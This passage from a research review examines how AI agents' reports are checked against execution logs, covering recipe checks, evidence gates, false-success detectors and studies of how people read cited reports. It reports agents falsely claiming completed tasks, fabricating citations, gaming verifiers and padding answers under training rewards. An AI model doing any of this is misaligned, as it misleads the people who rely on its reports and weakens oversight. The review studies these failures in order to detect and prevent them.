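Offering the tool made no significant difference for this writer, although the prompt explained the rules and how to run the check. Every placement that ran the check automatically during the edit removed all the errors. The placebo left 65 of the 138 errors, compared with 74 without a check, so being refused and having to try again explains little of the gate's success. The gate also did no better than feedback and took more than twice as many turns.

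The audit came close, but it led the writer to change 14 numbers that their recipes showed to be correct. Thirteen were in one paper, where the auditor and the recipe disagreed about which models to count. The auditor also needed about 19 turns per paper, which the table doesn't include.

How well an optional tool works may depend on which model writes the paper. With the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus 5.5 left none, but both took more than five times as many turns as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci did not test these two models without a check, so the low error counts may not be due to the tool. With feedback, neither model left any errors.

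They also tested Sonnet with a note from the "lead author" instructing it not to weaken the headline results and to keep every number about the paper's own method at least as favorable as before. Correcting a flattering error therefore meant disobeying the note. With feedback or the gate, Sonnet still corrected all 96 flattering errors and never altered a recipe to fit a wrong number. With the optional tool, it corrected 53, compared with 54 without the note.

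All the planted errors were in numbers that already had a correct recipe, so an automatic check was bound to expose them. The study therefore shows that these agents nearly always accept the right value once they see it, but not how many real errors the check would find.

### When the recipe computes the wrong thing

A separate test gives a better estimate of the detection rate. Agents revised papers from ten repositories, adding or changing 1,192 numbers, and two models independently audited a random sample of 300. Both models judged about 4% of the sampled numbers to be wrong. People then recomputed 122 of the 300 by hand, including all the disputed ones, and found 16 errors. Recomputing the recipes caught 14 of these errors, while a program that searched for stored values caught three.

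In both missed errors, the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. For example, one paper reported 14 data series and the recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the sentence should have given 12.

The web-service agent could make the same mistake. If its recipe averages the staging measurements, the result is 148, and "the production response time is 148 ms" passes all three rules. The recipe still shows which file the number came from. PaperAnchor doesn't compare the recipe's description with the sentence, but a person or a second model could.

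Recomputation also flagged 24 of the 193 numbers that both model audits marked correct, a false alarm rate of about 12%. Some were flagged because their recipes computed the wrong quantity or read a prose note, and others because they had no tag. An audit by Opus 5.5, set to flag no more correct numbers than recomputation did, caught 12 of the 16 errors. Together, the two methods caught all 16, so Nguyen and Bagci suggest recomputing at every edit and occasionally running a strong audit to check meaning.

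### Reviewers quote errors but barely change their scores

Some writing agents already revise their drafts using feedback from an AI reviewer until the reviewer's score stops rising. To test whether wrong numbers affect such scores, Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the new values contradicted the rest of the paper. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values.

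| Reviewer | Fall in score with five wrong numbers | Typical difference between two reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, so even the largest drop is small. Haiku's score hardly changed when the researchers removed the experiments section and every table. The researchers conclude that the reviewers see the errors but don't act on them. However, a reviewer can quote a wrong value in its summary without detecting the error.

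In either case, an agent that revises for a higher score gains almost nothing by correcting its numbers. In the placement study, a new reviewer gave the papers an average score of about 27 whether or not they still contained the errors.

### PRIME and conclusions that need a complete set of checks

PaperAnchor's gate tests one number at a time, while *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies a gate to whole conclusions, such as whether a record meets an organization's requirements.

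Khosravi and Huo give the example of a company deciding whether a report of a software vulnerability is ready for investigation. The report needs a description. It also needs either a severity rating with an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or a link to a published advisory. Khosravi and Huo call each sufficient combination an evidence route. An agent that finds no curator review can err by accepting the report anyway or by settling for a weaker conclusion without checking for the link.

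PRIME fixes the routes to each conclusion before any checking starts and stores a hash of them, so nobody can rewrite the requirements after a failed check. The agent then chooses what to check, and a separate program, the runtime, records each condition as true, false or unknown. The runtime reports a conclusion only if every condition on at least one route to it, or to a stronger conclusion, has been established. The final text comes from fixed templates, so the agent can't add an unsupported claim in its own words.

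For the web-service report, the strongest conclusion might be that all tests pass on the delivered code, which would require a passing run with no later edits. A weaker conclusion, that all tests passed before the final edit, would require only the passing run. PRIME would allow only the weaker conclusion based on the current log, but a new test run could establish the stronger one.

PRIME also tells the agent about such opportunities. Its guidance identifies the strongest conclusion the agent can still reach with its remaining tool calls and lists the missing checks that would get there in the fewest calls. If the agent stops early anyway, an optional step called completion runs those checks.

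### The cost of refusing conclusions

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 held-out tasks based on public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points if the record supported them. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and had 20 tool requests per task.

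| Agent | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, but the agent sees the routes and its results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate alone | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

The highest possible average was 59.2, because many records don't support the stronger conclusions. With the gate alone, the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion it was allowed to report, and the average fell by about eight points. Some of the lost points had come from lucky guesses, since the scoring gives credit for true conclusions that the agent never checked. A model that answered without checking anything scored 30.3.

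The average fell sharply, to 8.1, when the gate accepted only the strongest conclusion. A gate for agents' reports should likewise let an agent say that it reviewed 31 of 40 files, instead of accepting only a claim that it reviewed all of them.

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence for checking during the work. Khosravi and Huo calculated the best score a perfect filter could achieve if it ran after the ungated agent had finished. That score was 43.5, well short of 59.2, because the filter could change what the agent reported but not what the agent had checked.

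The table's zero for unsupported conclusions was guaranteed, because the benchmark scores conclusions by the same rules that PRIME enforces, and software checks every condition exactly. On 240 other tasks, where a model had to judge passages of text, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions on 4.6%. Requiring a second judgment to agree reduced this to 0.8%, but the average score fell from 57.5 to 55.1. The second judgment rejected 65 of the first ones, 46 of which had been right.

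The routes can also be wrong. In another test, a model wrote the routes from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. On 600 real trial registrations, PRIME with completion reached unsupported conclusions in 3.2%. When a script applied the same routes to 1,999 registrations, it made 70 such errors, 55 of which involved a type of deadline extension that the model had left out of the rules.

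PRIME should work well for claims that recur in many reports, such as "all tests pass" or "the fix is deployed", because someone can define their routes once and reuse them. It would be much harder to write routes for everything an agent might discover in an open-ended investigation.

### Do writers retreat to vaguer claims?

An agent can avoid failing a check by claiming less. If the web-service agent writes that response times are "good", PaperAnchor has nothing to recompute. A check could therefore make reports less informative without making them more honest.

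The placement study provides some evidence of this. Sonnet added about 31 new numbers per paper without the recipe rule and only 10 to 13 with it. The drop was just as large when the check was optional, so the effort of writing recipes probably caused it, not the refusals. Nguyen and Bagci consider fewer, reproducible numbers a good trade, but they didn't measure whether the missing analyses would have been useful.

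The agents rarely deleted a flagged number. With feedback, Sonnet deleted one of the 138 planted errors and corrected the rest. Opus deleted seven of 46, though it also deleted four when the check was optional. Feedback probably helps because it includes the correct value, so correcting the number is as easy as deleting it. An agent has less reason to keep a claim if the checker can only mark it "unsupported".

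A checker can catch vagueness more easily if it knows what the report should contain. If the user asked for the production response time, a report without a figure is incomplete, however carefully the agent worded it.

### When verdicts become training rewards

The agents in these experiments were not trained against the checks. If a developer uses a checker's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, training favors reports that pass the checker, whether or not they are honest. Most of the evidence on this comes from models that answer factual questions, but training puts the same pressure on their answers as on an agent's report.

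*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests two rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The claim-level reward was the share of claims that retrieved documents supported. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction anywhere in the response, and 0 otherwise. The paper measures false claims in long answers and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the overall quality of answers.

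| Model | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Claim-level reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Both rewards made the answers more accurate, but the claim-level reward also made them worse to read. The model learned to add true statements that were irrelevant, or so general that they could hardly be false. The equivalent in an agent's report would be a long list of accurate claims about trivial actions.

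With the all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model mostly dropped false claims, so claiming less was an improvement. But this result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

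*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same shift to shorter answers. Adding a reward for matching the original model's number of claims lengthened the answers again, but with a trade-off in accuracy.

Rewarding relevance works better in some experiments. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained only for factual accuracy won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a reward for detail lowered this to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general facts. Rewarding both accuracy and relevance raised it to 54.4%, and the share of supported claims still rose by 23.1 percentage points.

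These gains may not be robust. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reran the training for that method and four others on a single 8-billion-parameter model and found almost no improvement over the untrained model. This may be partly because it used much less training than the original work. Even with the relevance term, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of the biographies. The other models that wrote long answers included such claims at least as often, so the reward did not discourage this padding but may not have caused it.

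Another of the five methods produced the model with the highest precision of all, but that model made an average of only 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. A high score can therefore be misleading, and Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and refusals alongside any accuracy score.

### Learning to produce the right-looking evidence

Rewarding an agent for citations can fail even if every citation points to something real. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe agents that learn to call search tools without using the results, because the reward depends on the form of the calls and the final answer. The researchers trained an agent to say whether each result was helpful and to cite its identifier. A program could confirm that the identifier existed, but the agent could pass that test by citing anything it had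 retrieved.

They therefore added a reward for depending on the evidence. Let q be the probability the model gives to calling the evidence helpful, and q′ the same probability after software replaces the cited text with something unrelated. When the model has called the evidence helpful, the reward is

q − q′,

so the model earns more if its confidence falls when the evidence disappears. On HotpotQA, a judge model accepted 67.2% of this agent's answers, compared with 61.7% for an agent trained with the usual rewards and the same tools. The new agent had also learned from examples generated by GPT-5, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

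An agent trained against a log checker could learn similar tricks. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if the agent has seen a line unique to that file. If an agent were rewarded for that count, it could print one such line from each of the 40 files and truthfully report that it had opened them all. The training task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) is a simple version of this problem. The correct answer has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two, so a response with ten wrong digits can earn full reward.

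Counting citations is riskier still. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and satisfy users. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the further-trained versions but not in the base models, a gap of 47.8 percentage points. A simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations gave higher scores to the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi cautions that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the fabrication, and that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

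A program can easily catch invented citations by looking them up in the log. Training on reports alone creates a harder problem. Smyth and colleagues point out that a grader without the log may score a false claim of completeness higher than an honest admission of partial work, so training could penalize disclosure. They did not test whether this causes overclaiming. Ding and colleagues similarly note that rewards based on a summary of a run can give an agent credit for work it never did.

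Giving the grader the log should help, but the grader may become less accurate as the agent trains on its verdicts. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which uses verdicts on citations as rewards for search agents, the grading model agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 criteria. Those criteria came from ten runs by a model that had not yet trained on the rewards. Training on them gives an agent an incentive to find the mistakes the grader still makes.

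None of these experiments trained an agent on a comparison between its report and its execution log. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that a writer trained to protect a result would be a harder test than one with a note in its prompt. A developer who trains on a checker's verdicts can reserve a different checker for measurement. If the agent's reports keep scoring better with the training checker but not with the other one, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the training checker.

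## What detection rates say about real reports

SAURON caught 97% of planted faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of sound cases. A supervisor can't infer from those two numbers how well SAURON would do on real reports, because a detection rate depends on how the errors arose, whether the researchers counted claims, criteria or whole reports, and who decided which cases were faulty.

### Planted, provoked and natural errors

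Researchers can plant an error by editing a correct log or report, as Basu did to test NabaOS. They can also provoke one by giving the agent a task that tends to produce it, as Guo and colleagues did with broken file readers. Natural errors happen during ordinary work, without anyone trying to cause them.

Sanayei and colleagues made every edit in their 637 pairs themselves, so they knew the correct verdicts without asking anyone to label them. But planted cases are unusually clear. For example, the researchers left out episodes where, after they deleted a tool call, a second identical call could still have satisfied the criterion. They also gave SAURON a single criterion per case, aimed at the behavior they had altered, so it didn't have to work out which behavior to check.

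Natural errors aren't always harder to catch. In the 100 episodes that people graded, the agent made the errors itself, and SAURON still found 97% of the unmet criteria. Its precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. But each episode came with about 26 specific criteria, and most agent reports have no such list.

### Claims, reports and labels

A false alarm rate of 2% per claim is much worse than it sounds for a long report. Suppose a report makes 30 sound claims and the checker's mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is

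1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45,

so about 45% of flawless reports would come back with a warning. To keep that share at 5%, the false alarm rate per claim would have to be about 0.17%. This is an illustration, and real mistakes tend to cluster. A checker that misreads one log format may flag ten claims in one report and none in the next, which would leave more reports free of flags.

Detection changes in the opposite direction. If a checker catches 60% of false claims, it will flag about 94% of reports that contain three of them, again assuming independence. Even with that high report-level rate, the checker misses more than one of the three false claims on average.

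Disagreement over labels also limits how precisely anyone can measure a checker. Two people graded each of SAURON's 100 episodes and agreed on 95% of criteria before a senior annotator settled the rest. They disagreed with each other more often than SAURON disagreed with the final labels. Model judges can disagree far more. In one case, one judge passed 6 of 30 research papers and another passed 12 of the same 30.

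Labelers sometimes disagree because they are marking different things. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a model mark where each failure began, and in 37 of 88 runs it marked an earlier step than the one people had marked as decisive. The people had looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, while the model looked for the first deviation that led to the failure. A checker that has to locate errors would score differently against each set of labels.

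### How many flags would be right

The value of a flag also depends on how common faulty reports are. Let p be the share of reports that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a checker with SAURON's rates checks 1,000 reports, of which 50 are faulty. On average, it flags 48.5 of the faulty reports and 19 of the 950 sound ones, so about 72% of its flags are correct. If 500 of the reports are faulty instead, it flags 485 of them and 10 sound ones, and about 98% of its flags are correct.

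A reader also wants to know how often an unflagged report is faulty. The last column of the table assumes that the checker catches only 60% of natural errors. All these figures are illustrative because nobody has measured SAURON on whole reports. Yang, He and colleagues found a contradicted or unsupported claim in 37% of everyday coding reports, which is close to the middle row.

| Faulty reports | Flags that are right | Unflagged reports with a fault, 97% detection | Unflagged reports with a fault, 60% detection |
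|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 37% | 97% | 2% | 19% |
| 50% | 98% | 3% | 29% |

If half the reports are faulty, the drop in detection from 97% to 60% barely changes how reliable the flags are, and 97% of them would still be right. But the chance that an unflagged report contains a fault rises from 3% to 29%. A team that looks only at flagged reports could therefore be satisfied with its checker for months without noticing how many faults it misses.

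### False success in benchmark runs

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies errors that nobody had planted. It defines a false success as a run in which the agent tells the user that the task is complete but the system's data show that it isn't. For example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

Advani collected 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families handle simulated customer service requests. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. False success accounted for 45–48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the result. Telecom had 15 cases of false success and differs in other ways, so Advani doesn't claim that the customer's ability to check caused the lower rate.

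The labels came from a text search of the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully". People checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5%. A second benchmark, AppWorld, did not require a text search because its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded agent designs that always write "success".

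Advani then compared two ways of spotting false successes among the runs that looked successful. One asks a language model whether the agent finished the task. The other uses a simple classifier that learns which words and word pairs tend to occur in false successes. Both were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. None of the five language models tested as judges scored above 0.64, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

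The judges tended to accept confidently worded claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 with the whole log and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which was the best result of any judge. All five judges are older models that answered in one pass. SAURON's results show that newer models do much better when they can search the log and the final state.

The classifier's results also show the effect of a low base rate.

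| Runs flagged | False successes found | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Only about 7% of these runs were false successes, so a false alarm rate of roughly 5% made half the flags wrong.

Advani's comparison of the best judge with the classifier at the 10% flag rate is unfair to the judge. Advani reports that the judge found 13% of false successes and the classifier found 72%. But the judge's published recall and precision imply that nearly half of its test runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of the runs. The classifier's lead in AUROC still stands, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate.

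The classifier learns what false successes usually look like and doesn't test whether the agent did what it claimed. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in 20–25% of cases. Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which runs a person should review.

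### The same classifier on different errors

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this type of classifier on failures with a specific cause. Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they act. If the harness has closed the program's input, nobody can answer, and the program may skip the action but still return a success code. This happened with 18 of the 156 commands tested. In other cases, the program goes ahead without an answer. In one run, a migration script dropped a database and returned a success code, and the agent reported that the rows "are still present".

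To provoke such errors, the researchers wrote 15 tasks in which a question must be answered before the requested action goes through, and had five open models attempt each task three times. A hidden script checked the final state. The agents falsely claimed success in 34 runs. The classifier, which flagged 10% of runs, caught six of these. Flagging runs at random at the same rate would have caught three or four.

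The classifier had at most 34 examples of false success to learn from, compared with Advani's 616, so this result doesn't refute Advani's. It does show that a detection rate of 72% on one kind of error can't be assumed for another. These errors are also hard to find in any log that records only a success code. The researchers reduced the false claims from 34 to 9 by keeping the input open and telling the agent when a program was waiting for an answer.

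### TRAIL and finding errors without a checklist

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, in which a checker has to find every error in a log and name its type. Four experts marked 841 errors in 148 logs. Most of the logs come from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark, and the rest from agents fixing software bugs in SWE-bench. The researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints to make it go wrong more often, so the errors are only partly natural.

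The main score, joint accuracy, requires the checker to identify both the right log entry and the right type of error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Scores have risen a great deal since then, but the size of the increase depends on how joint accuracy is defined. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) present a system from the company Deepchecks that judges each log entry separately, then the run as a whole. They divide the number of correct findings by the number of errors the checker reported, while Sanayei and colleagues divide it by the number of errors the experts marked.

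| Checker | GAIA | SWE-bench | Share of which errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepchecks system, GPT-5.4 | 0.616 | 0.638 | Reported by the checker |
| Single-pass judge, GPT-5.4 | 0.146 | 0.014 | Reported by the checker |
| SAURON, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.10 | Marked by experts |
| Single-pass judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.22 | 0.04 | Marked by experts |

A checker that reported one error per log and was always right would score 100% by the first definition but about 18% by the second, since the logs contain almost six errors each on average. The table therefore can't show whether the Deepchecks system is better than SAURON. In both studies, though, checkers that examined a log piece by piece did better than those that read it in a single pass.

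SAURON's score of 0.10 on the bug-fixing logs also understates its value for checking reports. It found 43% of the faulty entries there but usually gave the wrong error type, and someone checking a report needs to know which entry is faulty more than what type of error it contains. Still, 43% is far below 97%. TRAIL gives SAURON only general instructions, such as to look for formatting errors, and no final state to inspect. Also, 42% of TRAIL's errors concern formatting or failure to follow instructions, so the scores don't measure how well a checker catches overclaims.

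*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a GPT-4o judge on 143 of these logs, and the judge never picked the exact step where the error occurred. For comparison, the paper reports that always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the GAIA logs and 3% of the others.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Advani's labels depend on the benchmark being right to fail a run, which isn't always a safe assumption. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read logs from 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-Bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

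Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The claim that the tasks were flawed depends on the manual review of each one, because removing tasks that nearly every agent fails would raise the average even if the tasks were sound. If any of these flaws remain in tau2-bench, some of Advani's false successes may be true statements that the benchmark marked wrong.

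Logs also show differences between models that don't appear in outcome scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often. A checker that compared only the final outcome with the report would treat the two models alike.

The log can also be wrong. To grade a run, some benchmarks replay the correct actions in the same simulated environment the agent used, and the software may record those actions as the agent's own. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that this happened in 68% of 2,334 airline records from a public leaderboard. A checker could then confirm an agent's claim about an action it never took, because the grader had put a matching entry in the log.

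### EnvOS and who builds the test

Developers also tend to write the tests for their own checkers. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison, testing a checker on deliberately corrupted records from several sources. EnvOS tests agents in software that changes while they work, for example by moving a clinic appointment after the agent has seen it. The checker then decides whether the saved records support the result of each run.

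| Who made the cases | Corruptions caught | Corruptions accepted as clean | Sound records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers (insurance claims only) | 16 of 19 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| A model designed them from the rules; the researchers built them | 24 of 26 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Another model designed them and wrote the program that built them | 25 of 39 | 12 | 3 of 16 |

The checker gave no verdict on the remaining two cases in each of the last two rows. It did worst on the cases that the researchers did not help make, catching 64% of the corruptions and rejecting 19% of the sound records. The sets are small and contain different faults, so the drop isn't due only to who made the cases. Kadu and colleagues also dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in the last set, but their reported score uses the original labels. They caution that none of these figures estimates an error rate for real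 runs.

Simple log checks caught only four of the 39 corruptions in the last set. But a 143-line checker caught 11 of the 12 clinic cases it was meant to handle, the same number as EnvOS. More elaborate checking mainly helped with faults that the short program was not written to detect.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would start with a random sample of reports from ordinary work, including reports that nobody complained about. People would then check every claim against the log and label it without seeing the checker's verdicts. They would need to label reports the checker passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody could count the errors it missed. Kirgis and colleagues add that the labeled cases should be separate from those used to refine the checker's instructions.

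Omissions need their own labels. One way to get them is to have people read the log and, before opening the report, list the events a reader should know about. Otherwise the report's selection of events may influence what they consider important.

The results should include false alarm rates per claim and per report, and the share of reports that were faulty, so that readers can recalculate how often a flag would be correct in their own setting. Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the use. Kirgis and colleagues point out that for rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, people can easily review every flag, so the checker should above all avoid misses. When there are thousands of routine reports, false alarms may use up all the time people have for review.

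No published test of a report checker meets all these conditions. The 435 coding reports that Yang, He and colleagues labeled would be a good starting point, although their labels don't cover omissions. With 162 faulty reports, a measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. A measured false alarm rate of 2% on the other 273 reports would be compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 4%. If only 5% of a team's reports were faulty and the checker caught 90% of them, between 54% and 83% of its flags would be right, depending on where in that range the true false alarm rate fell. A useful test therefore needs many more sound reports than faulty ones.

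## How readers use reports with citations

A checker is only useful if the person approving the work acts on its findings. Citations and flags can raise that person's trust in the report, prompt them to look at the evidence, and help them find errors. The first two effects don't guarantee the third, since people may trust a false claim because it has a citation, or open the right log entry and miss the problem.

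### Trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The cited web pages were relevant to the answer for some participants and picked at random from earlier participants' questions for others.

Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the paper doesn't test that 0.13-point difference. It tests random citations only in answers where participants had checked them, and people trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. The analysis also treats about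 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten, so small differences look more certain than they are.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence that bad citations can raise trust. They showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

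Higher trust does no harm if the report is sound. But these readers mostly responded to whether a citation was present, so an agent that cites the wrong log entry could gain as much trust as one that cites the right one.

### Checking

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study rarely checked the citations. The researchers counted a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. This happened for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust.

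Colored marks can direct readers' attention to weak evidence. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. In one version, software underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its words matched the source. Participants who hovered over both strong and weak matches did so about 3.2 times per weak match and about 0.9 times per strong one. Most of the yellow and red quotes (79 of 84) were in fact wrong.

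The study's headline result, a sixfold increase in hovering, is less impressive because nearly all the additional hovers were on the underlined quotes, which didn't respond to hovering in the plain version. Hovers on the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell from about 90 to 30. People opened an average of 2.6 sources with the colors and 1.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Their trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people noticed more of the wrong quotes.

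### Finding errors

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured errors in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

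| Format | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people agree more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong, but more than two-thirds still accepted the wrong answers. They also felt more confident about those answers than people who saw no sources.

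One reason for the modest effect is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of all agents' citations.

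Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could have spotted these errors without clicking anything. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

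Links had a much larger effect in a study of medical records. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested an interface that displayed patients' notes beside summaries written by GPT-4. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty participants answered questions about summaries that contained real errors. With the links, they got 70% right and took 1.8 minutes, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without them. They didn't report greater confidence with the links.

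This is the most encouraging result for linking claims to log entries, but the conditions were favorable. A typical note was about 300 words long, and each question directed the reader to the part of the summary that was wrong. Someone approving an agent's report doesn't know which claim to doubt, and the log may be hundreds of times longer. Medical experts also reviewed 159 of the links and found that 12 were incorrect and another 18 joined passages that differed slightly in meaning.

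### People reviewing agents' logs

Few controlled studies have people review an agent's log. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that relatively few evaluations of agents examine human oversight methods. Their three studies come closest to the task of approving a report. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used or reviewed an agent that browses the web.

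In the first study, participants ran the agent and could read a log of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log that recorded three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

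The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked phrases to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so these figures are only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing how well the agent carried them out.

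For the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full log in one interface. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting a requirement showed the relevant parts of the log. Participants judged eight results, four in this interface and four in a plain one.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the plain interface to 77.1% with the new one, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that the whole gain came from accepting more correct results. Participants rejected two correct results in the plain interface and none in the new one, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong results in both. They found errors faster with the new interface (230 seconds instead of 271), but when they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong judgment rose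 from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

Marks could still help despite this result. The researchers made the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check if the agent had wrongly recorded it as complete. A checker that compares claims with tool results would put a red X on some of those errors. Participants could also use the web freely, and several did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces.

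### Quoting an entry or linking to it

Most people don't open sources, so a report should show the decisive evidence without requiring a click. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what to show by asking people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with and without help from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw its search results and selected quotations.

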